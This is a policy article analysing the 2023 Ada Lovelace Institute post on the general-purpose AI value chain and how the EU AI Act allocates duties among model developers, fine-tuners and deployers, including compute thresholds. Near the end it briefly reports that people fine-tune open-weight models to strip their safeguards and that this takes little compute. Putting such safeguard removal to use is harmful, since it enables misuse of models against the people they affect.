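# "The value chain of general-purpose AI" (2023) and the division of duties in the EU AI Act

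## The draft AI Act and models without a fixed purpose

*The value chain of general-purpose AI* (2023), by Sabrina Küspert, Nicolas Moës and Connor Dunlop, is a blog post about how general-purpose AI (GPAI) reaches the market and what that means for European law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation for data and AI policy, published it on 10 February 2023. A GPAI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. One of the post's examples is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The "value chain" is the sequence of companies and activities that turns such a model into a product someone uses. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and Küspert and colleagues wanted to know which company in that sequence should carry which legal duties.

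### A law about products

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (21 April 2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system counted as high-risk if it was part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its intended purpose fell in a listed area such as hiring, access to education or critical infrastructure.

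The draft Act defined "intended purpose" as the use the provider had in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Küspert and colleagues point out that EU product law generally relies on intended purpose. A lift manufacturer, for example, knows what a lift is for and can test it against that use before selling it.

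Most of the duties fell on the provider, whoever developed a system (or had it developed) and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, govern the training data, write technical documentation, and make sure the system was accurate and robust. Before selling the system, the provider had to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it met these requirements. The customer only had to follow the instructions, keep records, watch for malfunctions, and make sure that any input data it controlled was relevant.

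A model with no single purpose does not fit this scheme. Mozilla's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) gives a hypothetical case. Company A wants to summarize writing samples from job applicants. It uses company B's text model through an API, which gives customers access over the internet while the model stays on B's servers. To improve the summaries, A fine-tunes the model by training it further on samples from earlier applicants. Sifting job applicants is a high-risk use, but B sold the model without a declared purpose and does not know that anyone is using it for recruitment. A has never seen B's training data or design specifications, which B may regard as trade secrets. As a result, neither company can meet all the legal requirements for a provider.

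The Commission's draft put the whole burden on the customer. Under its Article 28, a customer who changed a system's intended purpose, or modified it substantially, became the provider. The developer's model had no intended purpose, so it could not be a high-risk system. The draft never mentioned general-purpose AI, but the effect was much the same as exempting it. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Engler and Renda concluded that developers of these models would "usually, perhaps almost always, be exempt from the AI Act's oversight". In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) trace the difficulty to the Act's risk levels, which are assigned by purpose, when general-purpose AI has no specific one.

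### Upstream provider, downstream provider, deployer

An upstream provider develops a GPAI model and places it on the market. A downstream provider builds an AI system on such a model, usually someone else's, and offers the system under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the 2021 and 2022 drafts, deployers were called "users", which Engler and Renda found confusing because the word seldom referred to individuals.

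The law treats building a product on a model very differently from using that product, although the last two roles are both "downstream" of the model and easy to confuse. Suppose a software firm had fine-tuned B's model into a tool for summarising applications and sold it to a hundred employers. The firm would be the downstream provider and would have to assess and document the tool. Each employer would be a deployer, with lighter duties. Mozilla's company A is both, since it adapts the model and then uses the result itself.

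"The value chain of general-purpose AI" loosely groups developers, deployers and operators of applications as "downstream actors" in its table of business practices. This grouping suits a post about who controls the model, but a reader who wants to know which duties each actor has must separate them again.

### The Council's position of December 2022

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to agree on the Act before it could become law. Parliament settled its position only in June 2023. The Council addressed general-purpose AI first, and its position changed along the way. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed an article under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself create duties. Engler and Renda read this as clarifying what the Commission's text already implied.

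France, which held the Council presidency next, reversed Slovenia's approach. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a draft of 13 May, replaced the Slovenian article with Articles 4a to 4c. These applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. The requirements covered risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt.

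Ministers adopted the Council's common position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The text they considered, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept the three articles but changed how they would work.

Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems were subject only to the duties in Article 4b and to general rules such as the list of prohibited practices. This applied whether or not the system came as a pre-trained model and whether or not the customer would fine-tune it. The definition of general-purpose systems also covered open-source software, which anyone can download and change.

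The core provision, Article 4b, extended the full chapter of high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes, including the record-keeping and human oversight requirements that the French list had left out. The requirements would not apply until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation. It would have had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do this. The same delay applied to most of the accompanying duties, such as the conformity assessment (which the provider would carry out itself) and monitoring after sale. According to the Council's covering note, this route would let member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

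Article 4b also required upstream providers to cooperate with companies building high-risk systems on their products and to give them the information they needed to comply. This duty applied whether or not the implementing acts had been adopted. Because general-purpose systems have no fixed purpose, another paragraph defined "intended purpose" for them as possible high-risk use. This brought upstream providers into the scheme but did not explain how anyone could test a model against every possible high-risk use.

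Article 4c exempted providers from all of Article 4b if they had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent further misuse.

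The scope of this exemption depends on the words "sufficient reasons", which the article did not explain. On a strict reading, the exemption would almost never apply to capable text models, because their developers would almost certainly foresee that some customer will use them to screen job applicants. On a lenient reading, a sentence in the terms of use would be enough. Mozilla, writing about an October draft, assumed the lenient reading and argued that upstream providers could shield themselves by excluding high-risk uses. An exempt provider would have been released from every duty in Article 4b, including the duty to share information. Under Article 23a, a company that put a general-purpose system on the market as a high-risk system became its provider and took on all of a provider's duties. If it did so against the upstream provider's instructions, it would have had those duties but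 no right under Article 4b to the information it needed, which would have left Company A in the same position as under the Commission's draft.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers met. But the provisions they adopted on general-purpose AI had not changed since a Czech draft of late September, according to *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, a note from the European think tank Open Future. The Council wording that Küspert and colleagues discussed in their post was therefore older than ChatGPT, which had made the subject famous.

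### Two proposals from outside the institutions

Engler and Renda objected to the view of the market behind the drafts. The Commission had assumed that one provider sells to one user, but Engler and Renda found at least seven arrangements in practice. For each, they worked out who would have been the provider of a high-risk system under the 2021 text.

| Arrangement | Who carries the provider's duties |
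|---|---|
| A company builds a system for its own use | That company |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | The client, though it may not fully understand the system |
| A company sells access through an application or API | The seller, unless the client puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use |
| A vendor sells software that trains a model on the buyer's data | Probably the vendor; possibly the buyer |
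| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning from customers' data | The vendor, unless the new data changes the system substantially |
| One developer trains a system and another fine-tunes it | The second developer if only its version is high-risk; otherwise possibly both |
| A company combines several systems into one | The integrating company, for the combined system |

GPAI models appear mostly in the arrangements involving API access, fine-tuning and integration. To divide the duties, Engler and Renda borrowed a test from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, which assigns responsibility to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify a risk and act to reduce it. With GPAI, the party best able to identify a risk may not be the one best able to reduce it, because the developer understands the model but does not know the setting in which someone will use it,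 and the company that applies the model in that setting cannot examine its inner workings.

Engler and Renda therefore recommended that upstream providers make soft commitments, such as stating which uses they had in mind and which they considered unsafe, or signing a voluntary code of conduct. They doubted that a full conformity assessment was feasible at this stage, since no developer could document a model for every use, and they warned downstream providers against treating an upstream assessment as a guarantee for their own product. They also wanted the Act to discourage, but not ban, API access for high-risk uses. A company that reaches a model only through an API cannot examine it properly or alter it much, and thorough testing is expensive because the company usually pays by the amount of data it sends. They would have exempted the publication of open-source models, leaving the duties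 with whoever put such a model to a regulated use. Küspert and colleagues cite this paper but reached a different conclusion on release, asking for the same basic requirements however a provider distributes its model.

Mozilla started from the same split in knowledge but asked for more. In the recruitment case, it argued, company B should meet the requirements "to the fullest extent possible" and undergo a conformity assessment. Where B cannot comply because it does not know how the system will be used, it should pass on what A needs. A should then test the system under realistic conditions and ensure that competent people oversee it. Mozilla would accept leaving the details to implementing acts only under a clear mandate, because it feared that the companies with the largest lobbying budgets would shape the acts. It would also have exempted open-source models, provided that the information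 needed for compliance was available to those building on them.

The main disagreement is over whether an upstream assessment is worth having before anyone knows how the model will be used. Mozilla's argument is stronger for some requirements than for others. Without knowing what A will do with the model, B can show how it collected and checked its training data, but not that the model summarises job applications fairly. An assessment limited to what B can show without knowing the use would avoid much of Engler and Renda's objection, although it would also prove less.

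### Is "value chain" the right term?

All these texts use the term "value chain", which nobody had defined very carefully. Antoni Lorente, in *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI* (2025), traces it to Michael Porter, the business scholar who introduced it in 1985 to break a single firm into activities such as design, production and distribution. In this tradition, the linked chains of many firms form a "value system", which is closer to what EU documents mean. The Commission used "AI value chain" in a white paper before the Act, and later drafts repeated it.

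Lorente criticises Engler and Renda for defining the AI value chain as the organisational process through which an AI system is developed and put into use. He argues that this misses how value arises in AI, because data, model architecture and computing power work in parallel rather than as successive steps. He cites the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft supplied computing power in exchange for privileged access to OpenAI's technology. A company in that position does not occupy one link of a chain. He also objects that the term "value chain" draws attention to economic value at the expense of social and political value.

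The objection is persuasive as an account of who profits from AI and why. It is weaker against the legal use of the term, which concerns who has enough knowledge and control to perform a given duty. A list of roles and handovers may be enough for that purpose, though it can leave people out. Engler and Renda omitted firms that only collect data, because no duty in the draft could fall on them directly, although such firms help determine how a model behaves.

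Lawyers and regulators still use the term for this narrower purpose. Recital 88 of the adopted Act, in the version at *AI Act Documents*, describes suppliers' role in the value chain and lists "model training, model retraining, model testing and evaluation, integration into software", in almost the same words as Engler and Renda's list of development stages. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses the value chain to distinguish model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, still treats the allocation of responsibility along the chain as an open problem two years after the Act's adoption.

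## What the post argues about control and responsibility

Küspert and colleagues wanted the law to give each duty to the company best equipped to carry it out. That depends on who controls the model, which in turn depends on the upstream provider's release strategy, or how it makes the model available to others. Release strategies change quickly and overlap in practice, so the post concludes that requirements for a model's design, quality and reliability should be the same for every release strategy, while methods of compliance and enforcement should adapt to the strategy used.

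This looks inconsistent at first, because if duties should follow control, and control varies with the release strategy, one would expect the duties to vary too. Whether they should depends on what "best equipped" means and which duties are being assigned.

### Who is "best equipped"?

The post does not define the phrase. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, written three years later about the adopted law, Fabian Teichmann separates four grounds for giving a company a duty:

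- **Control:** whoever decides how a model is designed or used should prevent the harm those decisions can cause.
- **Foreseeability:** the duty goes to whoever can reasonably anticipate the harm. A developer can expect people to write disinformation with its model, and an employer can expect that a recruitment tool might discriminate.
- **Benefit:** companies that profit from AI should bear a matching share of the burden of making it safe.
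- **Capability:** the duty goes to whoever has the skill, money and technical access to do the work. If a language model sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, the developer can change the training or add filters, which a customer usually cannot do. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data, which the developer cannot do for every customer.

Teichmann expects these principles to work together. To keep a high-risk system accurate, for example, the model developer trains a robust model and discloses its known limits, the company building the system validates it for its intended application, and the deployer monitors it in use. But the principles can conflict. A volunteer who publishes a capable model may understand its weaknesses better than anyone, but earn nothing from it and have no influence over what others do with it. Teichmann suggests resolving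 unclear cases by asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix the problem. This test leaves out benefit. Benefit is a reason for a company to pay for a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the company can provide one.

Other writers divide the question differently. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), which draws on the law governing suppliers of product components, also considers when in a system's life safety measures would be most efficient. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. Like Engler and Renda, they find that knowledge is split between developers and customers, and they add that some risks appear only when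 components from different companies interact. If they are right, often no single company is best equipped to handle a risk, though one may still be best equipped for a particular task, such as checking the training data or supervising the staff who use the system.

### What API and open-source release change

The post compares the two main release strategies of early 2023. With API access, customers' inputs and the model's outputs pass continuously through the provider's servers. With an open-source release, the provider publishes all or part of the model under a permissive licence and needs no further contact with downstream companies.

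A model's abilities do not determine who controls it. Küspert and colleagues describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as very similar to its rival Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI and RunwayML. OpenAI offered DALL-E through an API, so it could watch for misuse and cut customers off. Stability AI and RunwayML let anyone download Stable Diffusion, so they could do neither. A small firm building an illustration tool with DALL-E would have depended on OpenAI's servers and terms. With Stable Diffusion, it could have altered the model but would have had to find its own computing power.

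The table below reorganizes the post's comparison around five powers. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numerical values set during training.

| Who can ... | API access | Open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| inspect the parameters? | The upstream provider | Anyone who downloads them |
| fine-tune the model? | The upstream provider, and customers as far as it allows | Anyone with the files and enough computing power |
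| log misuse? | The upstream provider | Only whoever is running a copy |
| withdraw access? | The upstream provider | Nobody, once others have copies |
| supply computing power? | The upstream provider, as part of the service | The downstream company |

Later work confirms that a provider keeps little control after publishing a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no way to withdraw every copy. Hosting sites can delete a model, which hinders casual misuse, but determined people can keep copies or find them elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some substitutes for logging.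 Developers can, for instance, study abuse of comparable API models or embed watermarks and fingerprints that help to trace copies. These signals are harder to maintain when users hold the weights.

Küspert and colleagues saw both benefits and drawbacks in giving the provider more control. An API makes it easier to limit harmful content, but it concentrates power in companies that already have the most. Open-source release lets more people study, adapt and improve a model, but by early 2023 the lack of guardrails had led to sexist and racist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. They suggested that some labs may have chosen neither route because of this trade-off. DeepMind, for example, published research on its MuZero model and a partial, non-functional version of the code, but did not release the model.

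### Cases that fit neither category

The post briefly acknowledges that the two routes are not always distinct. It cites *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) here, which describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy" and notes that even downloadable models differ, since a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data. Three arrangements fit the table especially poorly, because in each, two companies share powers that the table assigns to one.

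Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a later explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a software company that fine-tunes a model through an API, using its clients' data, to build a recruitment service that it sells to employers. The software company chooses the data and the purpose. The upstream provider holds the weights and decides what changes customers may make, which according to the post can range from none to full freedom to fine-tune. Brown would require the upstream provider to test its model for bias and performance, because nobody else has the necessary access, and would give the software company similar duties as it refines the tool. The software company is in the same position as Mozilla's company A, except that it sells the result.

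Customers can also use open models through a hosting company. The post mentions in a footnote that Hugging Face, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run such models on their infrastructure. The host supplies the computing power and can log use or cut off customers on its own service, even though it may have had no part in training the model. The upstream provider can do none of this, so the host is the best-placed company to deal with misuse of its service, yet the post's comparison gives it no separate role. Customers can download and inspect the published weights, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that they cannot know whether the host is running those weights or a modified or substituted version.

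The post's second table lists seven business practices beyond ordinary API and open-source release. One is the "white label" model, in which an intermediary such as a technology consultancy resells a model, or access to its API, to its own customers. If the intermediary resells API access, the upstream provider can still shut the service off but may see only the intermediary's account, not its customers. If the intermediary relicenses the model and runs it independently, it also gains most of the technical control. In both cases, the end customer may have no contact with the company that trained the model, and commercial secrecy may keep the customer from learning about known faults. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that such blurred roles make responsibility harder to divide and oversight more expensive.

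The categories are also unstable. According to the post, one company often imitates a model that another offers through an API, then publishes the imitation as open source. Companies also change strategy. OpenAI, the post's leading example of API release, published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. The French developer Mistral uses both approaches at once. Its fine-tuning platform covers both its open-source and its commercial models, according to MLex's *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down*. The post's second table lists other practices, including selling copies of the weights like ordinary software and running marketplaces for models. Küspert and colleagues did not know how common these would become, which was part of their case against writing the release strategies of 2023 into law.

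### The same requirements, enforced differently

Their other reason was that different requirements for different distribution channels would distort competition. If open-source release brought lighter duties, for example, a provider could reduce its legal burden by changing how it distributed the same model. DALL-E and Stable Diffusion would also have competed under different rules despite being so similar.

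The same duties can apply to every upstream provider and still follow control, as long as they concern work done before release, when each provider controls its model's architecture, training data and testing. OpenAI and Stability AI could both have documented how they trained their image generators, but after release only OpenAI could have searched its logs for misuse. The post does not make this distinction explicitly. But it says that compliance and enforcement must adapt to different business models, and it expresses doubt that a "one-size-fits-all" regime such as the AI Act suits GPAI, so it cannot be read as arguing that regulators should treat every provider identically.

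The same requirement may also call for different tests depending on how a model is released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends additional testing for open-weight models because users can fine-tune them and remove the safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A provider that offers a model through an API and controls fine-tuning can block some of these changes and respond to others as they appear.

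Brown made a similar analysis but concluded that the more control a developer's release strategy gives it, the more responsibility it should have. This makes sense for duties such as monitoring customers and stopping misuse. If the rule applied to all duties, however, it would reward providers for giving up control, even though testing before release matters most when the release is irreversible.

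### Should the duties fall on the model at all?

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, wanted rules aimed mainly at high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. Their working paper, which first appeared in February 2023, the same month as the post, mainly criticised the Council's text. A language model can summarise patient files or rate applications for jobs, credit and insurance. Under the Council's rules, its developer would have had to identify and reduce the risks of every such use, including many that no customer would ever pursue. Hacker and colleagues thought this would be nearly impossible and would waste resources. They compared models to screws, which have to meet aerospace standards if they go into a spaceship but not if a DIY shop sells them for general use.

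Under the proposal in "The value chain of general-purpose AI", the high-risk duties would therefore have fallen on companies that adapt or use a model for a specific high-risk purpose, such as grading CVs. Upstream providers would have had fewer duties. They would have had to help their customers comply and report on performance, incidents involving harmful content and how they responded. They would also have had to audit training data for misrepresentation of protected groups, because bias is easiest to prevent at its source.

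That last duty addresses what Hacker and colleagues call a "regulatory dilemma". Regulating only developers may demand far too much work of them, but regulating only their customers burdens companies that lack the information or money to comply. They proposed requiring both to cooperate, with confidentiality agreements and court orders to protect trade secrets. The companies could divide the work by contract but would remain jointly liable to anyone harmed, up to the point where a company's influence over the system ends.

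The post never specifies what the "design, quality and reliability requirements" would contain, so it is unclear how far this conflicts with the post. Its first table does mention checks that do not depend on a particular use: testing general accuracy and robustness, documenting technical information, and cybersecurity. A law limited to such checks would avoid most of the problem, as it would with Engler and Renda's similar objection. The two sides would still disagree about robustness, which Hacker and colleagues would leave mainly to downstream companies. Their comparison with screws is least convincing here, because a spacecraft manufacturer can test a screw thoroughly, which an API customer cannot do with a model. Brown also notes that one error by a model's developer can carry over to all the model's downstream users.

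### Volunteers and companies

Equal requirements may be unfair to open-source developers, who cannot control later use and often have little money. Their lack of control is less of a problem if the requirements concern work before release, because a volunteer can document the training data even if the model can never be recalled. The cost of compliance is a stronger objection. Hacker and colleagues predicted that only wealthy companies, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, could afford to comply with the Council's rules, which would concentrate the market further. They pointed out that Stable Diffusion came from a research project at LMU Munich, and that the draft's research exemption would probably have lapsed once the developers released the model.

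In partial reply, the post distinguishes grassroots developers who volunteer their time from companies that use open-source release as a business strategy. A company can give a model away and then charge for hosting, consulting or an enhanced version. It may also gain investors, partners and a pool of researchers who already know its product. In Teichmann's terms, volunteers usually benefit less and have less capability, and both are reasons for lighter duties.

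However, the volunteer's model is as hard to recall as the company's and can do the same harm. It may also be difficult to tell volunteers and companies apart. Stable Diffusion, for example, had both academic origins and commercial backing. The adopted Act relaxes some duties for open-source models. Teichmann explains this by the provider's loss of control, while the post suggests a different reason.

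### Five challenges

The post ends with five challenges for lawmakers, phrased as questions, and answers some much more fully than others. It cites no article of the draft Act and does not say which company should carry out a conformity assessment, keep records or report an incident.

How the law should define GPAI remains open. Küspert and colleagues wanted an evidence-based definition that recognised degrees of generality, and they suggested a temporary code of conduct while methods of measuring generality matured. Hacker and colleagues complained that the Council's definition seemed to cover even simple image or speech recognition systems, and they proposed requiring significant generality in a model's abilities, tasks or outputs.

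The post also raises, but does not answer, the question of how to account for the incentives behind open-source releases. It explains why volunteers and companies differ, but not which duties should not apply to volunteers or how a regulator would recognise them. Its one practical suggestion is to engage with open-source communities.

The post comes closest to an answer in its discussion of future-proof regulatory tools, where it sets out the principle of equal requirements and adaptable enforcement. Regulators would monitor changes in the value chain and update their guidance, without rewriting the requirements each time a new business model appeared. The post leaves lawmakers to decide what the requirements are and who would check them.

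To build the capacity for oversight, the post calls for technical expertise at all levels of government, coordination between regulators and leading labs, and possibly an "ecosystem of inspection" in which academics and civil society groups could assess models independently. But it does not propose a particular regulator, a budget or a legal right of access to models.

The last challenge is how to include the views of people affected by AI, so that its benefits are shared fairly. The post says that policymakers need to find ways to engage them, especially those they usually leave out, but it proposes none. Hacker and colleagues proposed something more concrete, borrowed from EU rules for online platforms. Users could report harmful outputs, and developers would have to prioritise reports from registered "trusted flaggers", who might be individuals or campaign groups. This would help people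 get faults corrected after release, but would give them no say in how companies design the models.

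## How the adopted Act divides duties

The adopted AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. It places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models because of what the models can do, and on companies that build high-risk systems because of what the systems are for. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

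### Which models count

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which matches the post's call to treat release strategies equally. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

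The Act does not specify how much generality is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of calculations that went into training, as a stand-in. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Some models below the threshold still count, and some above it do not. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count, even at ten times the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

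They also settle who the provider is in some arrangements that the post found hard to classify. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another firm still builds the model into a product for sale in the EU, that firm becomes the model's provider, even though it did not train the model.

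### What a model provider owes

Every GPAI provider starts with four duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
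- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for downstream providers covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions and where the data came from. The documentation for the AI Office also covers the training process and the computing power used. Model providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

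Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most capable, but not by arguing that its safeguards have already dealt with the risk.

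Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from both documentation duties, and a related article exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that permits only research, or that requires large companies to seek separate permission, does not qualify.

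Charging for the model also ends the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes indirect charges such as free academic use combined with paid commercial use, compulsory support contracts, and hosting the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access usually counts too. Optional paid support does not, and neither do premium versions sold alongside a model that remains free. A company can therefore keep the exemption while giving a model away to attract customers for its other services. The post argued that lawmakers should distinguish such companies from volunteers, but the exemption in the Act depends on how the provider distributes the model, regardless of its motive.

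### A screening tool, from model to employer

In the recruitment example, a software firm builds a tool on another company's model to rank job applicants, and a private employer uses it. Such tools remain high-risk under the adopted Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The table shows each company's duties once all the rules apply, assuming that the model has no systemic risk, the firm has not changed it substantially, and the open-source version qualifies for the exemption.

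| | Model used through an API | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation for the AI Office; information for the firm; copyright policy; training summary; written agreement with the firm | Copyright policy; training summary; written agreement with the firm |
| Software firm | Risk management; data governance; documentation; logging; provision for human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; conformity assessment; registration; monitoring after sale | The same |
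| Employer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the tool; use relevant input data; keep logs; report problems; inform staff and applicants | The same |

Only the developer's duties change. The firm remains responsible for the whole tool even when it cannot examine the model inside. Publishing the tool as open source would not help the firm, because the Act covers high-risk systems whatever their licence (Article 2(12), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

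Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of items supplied, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page shows. The article exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not of GPAI models. The developer of an open-source GPAI model may therefore owe the system's provider an agreement under Article 25 even if it owes no documentation under Article 53. It is unclear how they would conclude one, because the developer may not know that the provider has downloaded the model. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, but these would help only if the two are in contact.

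Article 25 also makes someone the provider of a high-risk system that another company first put on the market if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the employer skipped the software firm and set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in the table's second row. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

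But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information to meet them, much like Mozilla's company A under the 2021 draft. The software firm is better placed because it built its own system on a model, so it can rely on Article 53 and Article 25(4). A developer cannot avoid its duties under either provision by prohibiting use for recruitment in its terms of use.

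### When fine-tuning makes a new provider

The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a GPAI model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

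A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the line at 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- Below the line: the software firm fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens of job applications. This takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.001% of the original.
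- Above the line: another company continues the training on 6 trillion tokens in other languages. This takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of the original.

The firm would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold, so ordinary fine-tuning would almost never meet it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently do so.

A modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it must use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. The file for the AI Office includes the compute figure, but the minimum information for downstream companies does not. A modifier may therefore face a much stricter test because the developer has not disclosed the figure to it.

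A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model. When a company fine-tunes a model through an API, the upstream provider still holds the weights. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of which company has modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

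The one-third test still applied in December 2026. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. A July 2026 note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably an error rather than a sign of a revision.

### The upstream duties came first

GPAI providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

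The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The reporting channel may be the software firm's only practical way to put pressure on a much larger supplier. Mätzler, whose company represents GPAI providers before the authorities, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

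*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The software firm and the employer have more time to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that supervise and assess high-risk systems.

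The delay also affects the developer. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until December 2027, the software firm can expect information from an API developer under Article 53, but an exempt open-source developer does not owe it documentation or a written agreement.

There is a reasonable case for this order. A firm cannot assess its tool properly before it understands the model, and without standards it would have had to guess what regulators would accept. However, the order leaves job applicants less protected for now. Data protection and discrimination law already cover them, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to test a screening tool before selling it.

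### Small changes and open models

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little fine-tuning. Under the one-third test, someone who removes them will almost never count as a model provider. If the result is not a high-risk system, they may have no duties under the Act beyond its general prohibitions and transparency rules.

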